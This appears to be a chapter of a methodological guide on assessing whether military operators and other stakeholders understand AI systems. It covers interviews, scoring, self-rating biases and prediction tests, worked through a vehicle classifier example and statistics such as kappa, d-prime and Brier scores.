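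People learn something about a system when they answer questions about it, even neutral ones. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly make people explain the system to themselves, which tends to improve their understanding. An operator may therefore finish a two-hour session knowing more than the colleagues she is supposed to represent. The tester should record what she believes at the start, and find other people if he later needs a group that hasn't been questioned.

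### Questions for the school bus case

To expose the belief that the classifier can decline to answer, the tester has to avoid mentioning uncertainty for as long as possible. He could ask these questions in this order:

1. "A school bus drives into view. What appears on your screen?" An operator with the false belief is likely to say "nothing" or "unknown".
2. "Write down everything the screen can show next to a vehicle." The right answer has four items.
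3. "The screen reads 'rocket launcher'. What else could the vehicle be?" It could be anything on the road. "A tank, maybe" suggests that she expects mistakes only among the four familiar types.
4. "Two vehicles both get the label 'truck'. How can you tell whether the software is equally sure of both?" She can't, from this screen.
5. "True, false or don't know: the software labels vehicles of types it has never seen."
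6. "True, false or don't know: the software leaves the label off when no type fits."

The last two go at the end because they reveal the possibility. The fifth statement is true and the sixth is false, so someone who agrees with everything will get one of them wrong. The "don't know" option is there to discourage guessing. Suppose that 24 of 40 operators know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other 16 guess. About 32 will answer correctly, and the tester will report that 80% understand something that only 60% do.

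Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. The confidence rating is worth the extra minute because an operator who is wrong but unsure may ask for a second look, while one who is wrong and certain probably won't. The tester should also change the vehicle from one session to the next, because operators talk to each other. If every session uses a bus, everyone in the unit will know the answer by the third day without necessarily knowing what the software would do with an ambulance.

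### Scoring the answers

Researchers usually score free answers by breaking them into short statements and comparing these with the expert's. For example, Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six complete propositions, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed", in an explanation of a car's cruise control. The share of these that also appears in the user's explanation indicates how complete her mental model is.

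Completeness is a poor score on its own because it doesn't penalise false statements and counts anything the operator left unsaid as something she doesn't know. For each item in the expert description, the scorer should therefore record whether the operator stated it, contradicted it or didn't mention it, and the interviewer should ask about the unmentioned items before the session ends. Adding up the items is also risky, because an operator who gets four of the five statements right scores 80% even if the one she gets wrong is the critical one about the bus. The results should show each statement separately, and the evaluators should decide in advance which ones nobody may get wrong.

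People often speak imprecisely, so scoring takes judgement. An operator who says "it would flag that" may mean that the software would display a warning, or that it would label the vehicle a launcher. Two people should score every transcript independently, without knowing how the operator performed in trials, and then check how far they agree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two raters read fifty transcripts and decide whether each operator believes the classifier can decline. Both say yes for 12 operators and no for 30. Rater A alone says yes for 5, and rater B alone for 3. They agree on 42 of 50, or 84%. But since most answers are "no", they would often agree even if they weren't reading carefully. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

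κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Rater A says yes 34% of the time and rater B 30%, so *p*ₑ = 0.34 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.564, and κ = (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.63. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

Many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.63, but the raters should re-examine the eight disagreements here because each involves an operator who may hold a dangerous belief. They should calculate kappa before discussing the disagreements, then tighten the scoring rules and try them on new transcripts. Kappa is most useful when the belief is rare. If rater A finds it in two of the fifty transcripts and rater B finds it in none, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is 0.

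### Ready-made questionnaires

A standard questionnaire would take far less work than all this, but CDAO judged that existing scales suit military testing poorly. Its guidance of April 2024 lists behavioural measures, surveys and interviews as ways to assess mental models. Behavioural measures record what people do with the system, surveys collect answers to fixed questions, and interviews let people answer in their own words.

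The Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has seven statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software] works seems complete", which users rate from 1 to 5. An earlier version of the work, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), reported two analyses and concluded that the scale was valid. But the scale measures satisfaction, and Hoffman and colleagues note that a person may feel satisfied with an explanation when her understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The operator in the school bus case, for example, could have agreed strongly with all seven statements.

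They also offer a "goodness checklist", which puts almost the same seven statements in yes-or-no form for researchers who did not build the system. Other instruments include a trust scale and measures of how well the person and the software perform together. On a short curiosity checklist, users mark why they wanted an explanation. One of the six options is "I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed". An operator who ticks this option shows the tester, in a few seconds, where her mental model failed.

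No validated scale designed for military stakeholders' understanding of AI seems to have appeared since the guidance. In March 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* still used statements adapted from the satisfaction scale. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI. It found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of what a mental model is. The review ends with nine practical guidelines, which should make studies easier to compare but are not a questionnaire.

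A better scale would only partly help, because its questions would have to fit every system. Testers would still have to write their own questions about a particular system, such as whether this classifier has a fifth label.

### Why people's own ratings are weak evidence

The main reason to distrust "I understand how it works" comes from an experiment that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger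 for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. An operator may therefore judge fairly well whether she knows which buttons to press, but badly misjudge whether she knows how the software picks a label.

Chromik and colleagues repeated the procedure with AI. Their software used seven facts about a borrower to predict loan default, and showed in red or blue how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people recruited through a university took part under supervision by video call, and another 107 took part online by themselves. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the software worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and then saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, on which they were told that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each fact.

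| Average rating, or score | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making the predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct predictions out of 8 (guessing: 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings. After several minutes of making mostly wrong predictions, people were about as confident as before. Their ratings dropped when they saw the answers. Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the supervised group, whose members spent about eleven minutes on it, compared with seven in the online group. The online group did slightly worse on the predictions but felt more confident about them.

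Everyone went through the same stages, so the study had no comparison group that only rated itself five times. Some of the decline could therefore come from repeated asking, though the timing of the drops makes it unlikely that most of it does. The participants were educated people with no special knowledge of lending, and Chromik and colleagues accept that professionals such as risk managers may reason quite differently. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to a trained image analyst.

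Newer evidence points the same way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied how often an AI's explanations were correct and asked people to predict its decisions. When the explanations were always correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When 55% were correct, 37% still agreed, and people's ratings of their understanding fell less steeply than the accuracy of their predictions. Ratings tracked accuracy only among people who had fully correct explanations and got at least 16 of 20 predictions right. Testers have the least reason to worry about this group, and even there the correlation was weak to moderate (0.21 to 0.33).

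Explanations can also improve people's opinion of a system that is failing. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), software answered questions about pictures incorrectly. People's median rating of its competence was 1.0 without explanations and 2.0 with them.

Ratings can also understate what people have learned. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024) rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after seeing explanations of it, yet said in conversation that their understanding had improved. They had discovered how much there was to know and raised their standard for "good understanding". So if operators' average rating is still 4 after a training course, evaluators can't tell from the rating whether they learned nothing or a lot.

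Operators may rate their own understanding lower after writing an explanation because they have become more modest in general, so the drop may not show what they don't know about the classifier. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon lowers such ratings too. An operator with the model card one click away might also overrate her understanding, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count as their own knowledge whatever they can readily get from a search engine or an AI. Low self-ratings are still worth collecting because someone who says she is lost probably wants help, but high ones shouldn't count towards a pass.

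### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

An operator who answers all six questions correctly may still treat a launcher label as proof of a launcher when she is busy. It is then unclear which belief she holds, and researchers disagree about how much weight stated beliefs deserve.

Hoffman and colleagues are fairly optimistic that people can describe how they understand a system if the interview has enough structure, although they can't tell an interviewer everything. There is also evidence that different methods can produce the same account of a person's understanding. But they cite exceptions. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. In another, people controlled a simulated factory process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues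 that researchers should therefore look at behaviour too, and that the record of how people play a game with an AI reveals something about their mental models beyond their conscious answers.

Behaviour is also ambiguous. An operator may ask for a second look at a bus because she knows that the software had to pick one of four labels, because she distrusts all software, or because her sergeant told her to check everything. The tester sees the same action in each case and can only find out her reason by asking her.

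Using both gives better evidence than using either alone. The tester could first record what the operator does with a set of clips that includes a few buses and ambulances, then replay those moments and ask what she was thinking, and give her the knowledge test last. If she acts on the label and says the software would have given no label if it were unsure, he can be fairly confident that she holds the false belief. If she acts on the label but explains the four-label rule perfectly, more teaching about the rule will probably not help. She may have forgotten it under pressure, as Patriot's tactical director may have forgotten what readying a launcher would do, or she may have memorised it without seeing what it implied. If she checks the bus but believes the software can abstain, her caution protects her only until she gets busy or is told to work faster.

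Comparing methods settles only part of the dispute. When the results disagree, the tester learns that something is wrong but not which result reflects what the stakeholder believes, and she may have had no settled belief until he asked. When the results agree, it may be because every test took place in a quiet room with nothing at stake.

To save effort, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that testers could examine the mental models of a representative group of ten or twelve people and, if those with better models perform better, measure only performance in later studies. This is risky for the classifier for two reasons. If one operator in ten holds a false belief, a sample of twelve has a 28% chance of including none of them (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). And performance can indicate understanding only if the trials include vehicles outside the four types, since otherwise the false belief doesn't affect the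 score.

### Systems that write and act

The classifier at least has a short expert description. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, propose a workshop for a 2027 conference on how to study people's beliefs about agents and generative systems, which produce text or images. These systems are opaque and adaptive, and they increasingly work across a user's files, applications and the web. People's beliefs about them also change with use, so an interview may not reflect what someone believes a few months later. The workshop's open questions include whether results from different elicitation methods can be compared at all.

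Their example of a harmful false belief concerns programmers who use a coding agent. A .gitignore file lists files that version-control software should leave out of a project's shared record, often because they contain passwords. A programmer who assumes that the agent can't read the listed files may unwittingly send their contents to an outside company. As in the school bus problem, the user assumes a limit that the software doesn't have.

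Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found two further complications in the 88 studies. Some researchers ask about a particular system and others about AI in general, and an operator may well answer about AI in general when the tester meant the particular system. Naming the product and version in every question should help. People also understand AI through analogies and as something like a person. Comparing an agent that writes the commander's daily summary to a junior analyst may be useful, but a junior analyst would probably mention a missing figure, and the agent may not. The tester should ask what the operator infers from the comparison, for example, "If a number is missing from the log, what will the summary contain?"

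The most useful questions about an agent concern what it can access and what would stop it. The tester might ask the commander which files the agent can open, whether it can change the shared map, and what happens if it tries to message another unit. The answers don't depend on how the agent words its summary on a given day, and the developers can check them against its permissions. If the only thing stopping the agent from sending a message is a sentence in its instructions, both the expert description and the commander's answer have to include that.

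## Testing whether people can predict the system's behaviour

An operator who answers an interviewer's questions correctly has the right beliefs about the classifier, at least in a calm setting. A prediction test requires her to use those beliefs. Testers show her a case, she predicts what the system will do, and they score her prediction against what it did.

Testers first run the system on many cases to build an answer key. They then choose some of those cases, recruit people like the eventual users, and collect their predictions before showing them any output. Finally, they score the predictions and report the results. Most mistakes that can ruin the test happen before anyone makes a prediction.

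### Building the answer key

Testers should build the answer key with the version that operators will get. They should run the complete system and not just the model, since video compression or a threshold rule can change what appears on the screen. For each clip, they record the label on the screen and the actual type of vehicle. They also have to decide what counts as a success. If the software can show "uncertain", they must decide whether that is a success for a bus and whether it is one for a truck. Either answer is defensible as long as they settle it before they see any predictions.

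Recorded video works for the classifier because the classifier only analyses what the camera records. It works less well for a drone that flies closer to inspect an ambiguous object, since the recording can't show the view from the drone's new position. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, concludes that such systems need a simulation or a live trial. Where recordings are suitable, it recommends matching them to the output of the system's own sensor, because neural networks can be sensitive to differences in format and resolution.

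The key covers only the cases that somebody ran, so testers have to judge which other cases it can stand for. This is fairly easy with aircraft, because engineers know what drives flight performance and can infer performance throughout the envelope from a few test points near its edge. With AI, testers often don't know whether the factor they varied is the one the system responds to. Porter and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to find the edge of the road by the rise in the ground beyond it, such as a kerb. It does very well on roads with kerbs, but drives off a cliff because the ground there falls instead of rising. The car was using the same cue all along, but the testers were wrong about what that cue was.

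The same thing could happen with the classifier. Suppose it classifies 12 of 20 trucks correctly at dusk, and the testers write "fails at dusk" in their notes. The cause might be the camera, which uses a slower shutter speed in poor light and blurs anything that moves. An operator who predicts failures at dusk will then score well on the test but fail to predict the errors during a thunderstorm at noon. To find the cause, testers have to change one thing at a time, for instance by filming the same truck on the same road at dusk, once moving and once parked.

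Evaluators usually can't work out the correct answers to a prediction test by reading the system's code. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term "black box" for learned components whose reasoning testers can't see. In its example, a vision component might make a vehicle stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. The guidebook estimates that the conditions an autonomous system may meet could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations. Any answer key therefore covers only a small sample of those conditions, and it should list which ones.

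Porter and colleagues suggest that testers look for unpredictable behaviour as well as bad behaviour, which helps in choosing the sample. An unexpected success is as much a sign of a wrong mental model as an unexpected failure, while forces can plan around a failure they can foresee. Testers can apply this by writing down their own prediction for each clip before they run it. If a result surprises the people building the key, the clip probably belongs in the operators' test.

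### Logging what happens inside

A key is more useful if it also records how the system arrived at each output. Porter and colleagues recommend that developers build this logging into the system from the start. For the classifier, the log would contain the clip as the model received it, the four scores, the result of any threshold rule and the final label.

The tester can use the scores to decide how much precision he can fairly demand. In the school bus example, "truck" scored almost as high as "rocket launcher", so a slightly different clip might have produced the other label. An operator who predicts "truck" for that bus understands the software about as well as one who predicts "rocket launcher". Without the log, the tester would mark one right and the other wrong.

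Handwritten notes are a poor substitute for the clips themselves, because a note such as "Bus, dusk, light rain" describes thousands of possible clips, and the software may not treat them alike. Porter and colleagues point out that at this level of description, even software that always gives the same output for the same input is better modelled as partly random. People also think at this level, so the answer key should hold several clips for each description that matters, along with the share that the software got right.

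The Department of Defense warns that logging adds cost and complexity, can produce more data than testers can handle, and may still not explain an AI component. The classifier's log gives the four scores but not what about the bus's roof raised one of them. Suppliers may also refuse to allow logging. Porter and colleagues had encountered programmes that would not tell testers how their systems made decisions or let them attach recording equipment. Testers can still build a key from the clips and the screen alone, but they will know much less about which other cases it applies to.

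### Repeated runs

The classifier computes the same four scores every time it receives the same file, but many systems can give different outputs for the same input. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing describes AI models as often stochastic, meaning partly random. Even the classifier's output will vary in the field, because a live camera never delivers the same picture twice. If a system's output varies, the key should give a success rate for each case, which means running the case more than once.

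If the true success rate is 60%, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred runs reduce this to about 5. Greater precision therefore takes many more runs. As the Department of Defense notes in its autonomy guidebook, repeating the same conditions shows how much the system varies but not how it behaves in other conditions. If testers can do 1,000 runs, they will usually learn more from running a hundred cases ten times each than from running ten cases a hundred times each.

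A system that succeeds on a case 60% of the time still fails on it 40% of the time, so testers who collect failures from single runs will pick up many cases that the system usually gets right. They should choose the cases using one batch of runs and calculate the success rates from a fresh batch.

### Choosing cases

A random sample of clips usually contains too few failures. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of vehicles correctly. Forty random clips would include two failures on average, but about 13% of such tests would include none (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), and an operator who believed that the software never errs would get a perfect score on those tests.

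Testers therefore have to look for failures and include more of them in the test than operators would see in the field. The autonomy guidebook recommends automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries where performance changes. These searches can cover far more conditions than people could by hand. But the failures they find may be odder than the ones operators normally see, so testers should also take some from ordinary footage.

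Operators used to one error in twenty clips will predict too few failures if the test contains one in four. The tester should tell them that the test has more failures than normal, but not how many, because someone who knows there are exactly ten will limit her failure predictions to that number.

The other danger is that some feature happens to separate the failures from the successes in this particular set. If every failure in the test occurs at dusk and every success in daylight, an operator who thinks the software can't handle dark pictures and one who thinks it gets overloaded in the evening will both predict every outcome correctly. The participant in Popowski's experiment who always put the shorter post on top was lucky in the same way. To prevent this, the tester can include successes at dusk, failures in daylight, and pairs of clips that differ in only one respect. The tester can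 also try a few silly rules on the finished set, such as "fails if there are trees", and should change the set if one of them scores well.

### Choosing people

A prediction test, like an operational test, needs "representative personnel", a term from the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report on AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). These people are often the hardest to get. The available crew may have worked with the system for months and seen it fail in ways that no manual mentions. In that case, their score will be little help in judging how well a recruit who finished training last week can predict the system's behaviour.

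Testers should recruit from more than one unit and include the least experienced people who will be allowed to use the system alone. They should record each person's training and time using this version, and leave out anyone who helped build the answer key. If experienced and new operators score very differently, the report should give both results, because an average may not describe either group.

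Researchers use online volunteers for most prediction studies because they are cheap and plentiful. Volunteers are suitable for studying how people in general form expectations of software, but not for judging whether a unit is ready to use a classifier, because they lack the training and habits that come with the job.

### Collecting the predictions

Each operator watches the clips on her usual display, at the quality she would normally see, with the software's label hidden. After each clip she answers these questions:

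1. What will the screen show?
2. Will that be correct?
3. How sure are you that it will be correct, from 0 to 100%?

Each operator answers within about the time the job allows and sees the clips in a different random order. The first question should be open-ended, as in an interview, because operators would learn from a list of options that the software has four labels.

Testers need to hide the system's label until the participant has answered. If she sees "rocket launcher" next to a picture of a bus, she can tell that the label is wrong without knowing anything about the software. Spotting such errors is a useful skill, and testers may want to measure it separately.

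Evaluators should also withhold the correct answers until the test is over. If an operator gets feedback after every clip, her final score reflects both what she believed beforehand and what she learned during the test. She can learn from the questions even without feedback, so it is worth comparing her scores on the first and second halves.

### Scoring one operator

In a hypothetical test, the classifier gets 30 of 40 clips right. An operator correctly predicts 4 of the 10 failures and wrongly predicts failure in 3 of the 30 successes.

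| | She predicted "correct" | She predicted "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier was correct | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Classifier was wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

She got 31 of 40 predictions right, an accuracy of 77.5%. This is only slightly better than the 75% that someone who knew nothing about the software would have scored by predicting "correct" every time.

Failure detection is the share of failures that she predicted, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Testers can use it to spot someone who always predicts success, because that person scores zero. But it isn't enough on its own either, because someone who always predicts failure scores 100%. Testers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of successes that she wrongly predicted would be failures. Hers is 3 of 30, or 10%.

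Balanced accuracy is the average of her score on the failures (40%) and her score on the successes (90%), which is 65%. Someone who always predicts success, or always predicts failure, gets 50% however many failures the test contains.

A further measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from noise. It separates how well a person can tell failures from successes and how readily she predicts failure. The formula is

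*d′* = *z*(failure detection) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. For this operator *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.03. A value of 0 would mean that she can't tell them apart at all.

Suppose a more suspicious colleague foresees 7 of the 10 failures but raises 9 false alarms. His *d′* is 1.05, almost the same as hers, so he can tell failures from successes about equally well but predicts failure more readily. His accuracy is only 70%, which is worse than always predicting success. Yet he may be the better person to have at the screen. If a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and an unchecked wrong label wastes ten minutes, she would lose 74 minutes to checks and missed errors on these 40 clips, and he would lose 62. Checking every clip would take 80 minutes, and checking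 none would waste 100.

The measure *d′* assumes that a person's sense of impending failure follows two normal curves of equal width, one for failures and one for successes. It also gives no usable value when someone detects all or none of the failures, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, but in this test that would give a person who always predicts success a *d′* of 0.45, when it should surely be 0. With so few cases, the tester should look at the counts before trusting any summary of them.

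He should also be cautious about passing or failing an individual. Someone who assigned seven predictions of failure to the 40 clips at random would catch at least four of the ten failures about one time in twenty. The operator's result is therefore reasonably good evidence that she knows something about the classifier, but among twenty operators who knew nothing, one would probably do just as well.

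### Scoring forecasts when outputs vary

If a system succeeds 60% of the time in a given case, "correct" and "wrong" are both poor predictions. The operator should give a probability, and the tester can score it with a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. Let *b* be the probability she gives to success, and let *y* be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is

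(*b* − *y*)².

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast made with complete certainty that turns out wrong. If a stakeholder gives the system a 90% chance of success, she scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the system succeeds 60% of the time, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The best possible forecast, 60%, has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

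Even the best forecast scores well above zero because the outcome really is uncertain. With *p* for the true success rate, the expected score is

(*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term comes from the operator's mistaken belief and is 0.3², or 0.09, here. It is smallest when her belief is right and she reports it exactly, so she has nothing to gain by exaggerating. The second term comes from the system, and no operator can change it.

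Raw Brier scores are easy to misread. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, which in this case is close to the best possible forecast's 0.24. Testers should therefore subtract the best possible forecast's score from the operator's and report the difference. They should also compare the operator's score with the score from predicting the system's average success rate every time, since an operator who can't beat that hasn't shown that they know which cases are harder.

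If the key contains a success rate from repeated runs, he can compare her forecast with it directly and square the difference. The key's rate is itself an estimate, which adds error. With ten runs per case and a true rate of 60%, the squared difference is too high by 0.24/10, or 0.024, on average. That is over a quarter of the 0.09 he is trying to measure. With a hundred runs, the average excess is only 0.0024.

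### How many people and how many cases

Suppose that twenty operators each see the same ten failures and foresee 40% of them on average. That makes 200 answers, but they aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who understands what happens at dusk will get several dusk cases right, so one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

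1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person. If *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 200 answers are worth about 105 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 105) ≈ 0.09,

or roughly 9 points either side of 40%. A tester who ignored the correlation would claim a margin of 7 points.

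Recruiting more people reduces the margin more than giving each person more clips. Forty operators with ten failures each would bring it down to under 7 points, whereas twenty operators with twenty failures each would give the same number of answers but bring it down only to about 8.

All these margins are for estimates of how well operators in general would do on *these ten failures*. The failures are also a sample, and the 200 answers cover only ten of them. At the extreme, all twenty operators might foresee the same four failures, which happen at dusk, and miss the same six. Another ten failures might include one dusk case, or eight. Treating the ten failures as the sample gives a margin of about 30 points either side of 40%, and recruiting a thousand more operators would not shrink it.

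It is better to collect more failures and spread them across the operators. With fifty failures, each operator can still see only ten, and four operators see each failure. In the extreme case, the margin would drop from 30 points to about 14 with no extra work for the operators. The people building the key would have more to do, because if the classifier fails on 5% of clips, they will have to run about 1,000 to find fifty failures. The analysis should let both the operators and the cases vary, which a statistician can do with a standard mixed-effects model.

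### Separating perceived ability from perceived difficulty

An operator may expect too much of the classifier because she overrates it in general or because she doesn't know that classification is harder at dusk. These two misconceptions call for different training. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Markelle Kelly and colleagues showed a way to separate them using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same marks.

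In its simplest form the score *x* on a set of questions is

*x* = *f*(*a* − *d*),

where *a* is ability, *d* is the difficulty of the set, and *f* turns the difference into a score. Kelly's *f* first computes 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)), which lies between 0 and 1, and then converts this with some random noise into a whole number of correct answers. The new step was to apply the formula to the scores that people *predicted*. Working backwards from someone's predictions gives the ability she thinks the AI has and the difficulty she thinks each set poses for it.

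In an invented example, the classifier's true ability is 1.5, and the true difficulty is 0 for daylight clips and 1 for dusk clips. The classifier then gets 82% right in daylight and 62% at dusk. Two operators both predict 82% at dusk, so a test held only at dusk wouldn't show how they differ. The first also predicts 82% in daylight. She has the classifier's ability right at 1.5 but thinks dusk has a difficulty of 0, so somebody needs to tell her that dusk is harder. The second predicts 92% in daylight. He knows that dusk is harder but puts the classifier's ability at 2.5, so he needs to see more of its ordinary mistakes.

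In the experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers had matched the AIs' accuracy to the humans'. Two-thirds of the workers then learned the real scores. Estimates closer to the real scores earned a larger bonus.

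Workers who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who got feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but the estimates never became fully accurate. After all sixteen sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. Their estimates for the separate topics also stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underestimated how strong it was on some topics and how weak it was on others.

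The AIs included versions of GPT-3, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to what people expect of software now. The speed of the early learning is still a good reason not to give feedback during a test, because an operator could do much of her learning in the first dozen clips of a 40-clip test.

Kelly and colleagues asked for a total out of 12, and two people who both say "9" may disagree about which 3 questions will be answered wrongly. This limitation matters more for the classifier than for trivia, because an operator has to decide about one vehicle at a time and could predict totals perfectly without knowing which vehicles the software will get wrong. Totals are still useful to a commander, who decides whether to permit a whole mission.

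### Testing predictions through a task

Researchers can also infer people's predictions from their actions. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (June 2026) did this with 45 online participants. Software translated spoken French passages into English, sentence by sentence, and a second program used the English to answer a multiple-choice question. Participants could hear the French and read the English. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation, but they lost points for each replacement.

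The researchers chose 16 passages. In 11, a translation error made the second program answer wrongly, and in the other 5 the machine translation was good enough. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence replaced, so a participant who replaced one sentence out of four earned 9. Participants lost 6 points if they missed the sentence with the critical error. Fifteen participants had no extra help, another fifteen saw a written transcript of the French, and the other fifteen saw likely errors highlighted in the English.

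| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

The group with highlighting had the most correct answers but the lowest score, because its members often replaced whatever was highlighted, which is another example of the false alarm problem. Replacing every sentence would have given 100% correct answers and a score of 0, while replacing none would have given 31% and a score of −6. A good scoring rule has to penalise caution, or people who trust nothing will score well. The highlighting was also better than a real user could expect, because the software that produced it had the correct English text to compare with.

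Scores and accuracy rose during the task for people with fluent or intermediate French. Those with basic French got further from the best possible score as they went on, and tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty. Fluent speakers averaged 57.0 points, the intermediate group 40.5 and the basic group 38.5. The overall average of 45.1 does not show these differences, which is a good reason to report such groups separately.

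The scores may not measure a mental model. Participants saw the translation before they decided, so a fluent speaker could listen to the French and notice that the English was wrong without any idea of when the software tends to fail. Han and colleagues also sorted people into the language groups partly by how well they rated translations during the same session, so some of the difference between the groups comes from the sorting itself. Each combination of help and fluency had only four to seven people.

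The most useful finding for testers is that people improved fastest on errors that left the English incomplete or unnatural, and on those caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. They did worst at using the topic of the passage, even though the failures came mostly from sports and the successes mostly from science. Predicting failure whenever the topic was sport would have worked fairly well in this set. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed this, but a more observant group might have, and its high scores would have been little evidence of how well it understood speech translation. People who rely on awkward English as a cue can also miss mistranslations that read smoothly.

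### Predicting the output as well as whether it is correct

The scores described so far mostly measure whether people can predict if the system will be right. Operators also need to predict what it will do when it is wrong. Somebody might fire at a bus that the classifier labels "rocket launcher", but probably not at one it labels "truck". An operator who predicts that the classifier will mislabel the bus is marked correct even if she expects "truck" and it outputs "rocket launcher".

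Asking operators only whether the software will be right or wrong also hides why they predict incorrectly. One operator may answer "right" because she believes the software can decline to label a vehicle and will sensibly do so. Another may answer "right" because she mistook the bus for a truck. Both score zero, but the first needs to learn about the software and the second about vehicles. The tester can distinguish these cases by asking, "What will the screen show?"

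Most outputs are too easy to predict, because when the classifier is correct, an operator only has to recognise the vehicle to know the label. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier but could name every vehicle in the 40 clips would predict 30 outputs correctly and score 75%. The tester should therefore score predictions for the 10 failures separately. The operator who foresaw 4 of them might have predicted the label the classifier actually gave in only 2. Where two labels are nearly tied in the log, as with the bus, the tester should accept either.

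Asking for an exact prediction makes no sense for some systems, such as a language model that writes summaries. Nobody can foresee every word of a summary, and doing so wouldn't help much. The tester can instead ask about features that matter to a decision, such as whether the summary will mention a missing figure. To build the answer key, the tester can run the model repeatedly and count how often its summaries mention the missing figure.

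### Reporting the result

The statement "operators were 77.5% accurate" is nearly useless on its own. Readers need to know which version of the system the testers used, how they chose the cases, who took part, and what someone would have scored by always predicting that the system would succeed. Testers should also report the counts behind every percentage and whether the margin of error covers only new operators on the same cases or new cases as well.

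It should also estimate what the results would be in the field, because failures were far more common in the test. In the invented example, 4 of the operator's 7 predictions of failure were correct, or 57%. In the field, only 5% of labels are wrong. If her failure detection and false alarm rates stayed the same there, then among 1,000 vehicles she would predict 20 of the 50 failures and raise 95 false alarms, so only 17% of her predictions of failure would be correct. Her rates may change somewhat, since people who seldom see a failure tend to stop expecting one.

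The report should give each critical case its own line, and the evaluators should set the standard for these cases before the test starts. An invented report on the classifier might read: "Twenty operators from two units correctly predicted 40% of the failures in version 2 and wrongly predicted failure in 10% of the successes. The margin of error on the 40% is 9 points for new operators seeing the same ten failures, and could be as large as 30 points for new failures. Six of the twenty operators expected the screen to show no label for a school bus. The standard was that no operator should expect this."

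## Assessing commanders, acquisition staff, testers and developers

Predicting the label on forty video clips is a suitable test for an operator because she decides about one vehicle at a time. A commander decides about a whole mission and an acquisition officer about a contract, often without seeing the screen, so their tests have to use those decisions. A programme also has far fewer of them, perhaps one commander and two acquisition officers compared with hundreds of operators. The evaluator can therefore test them all and has little use for averages or margins of error.

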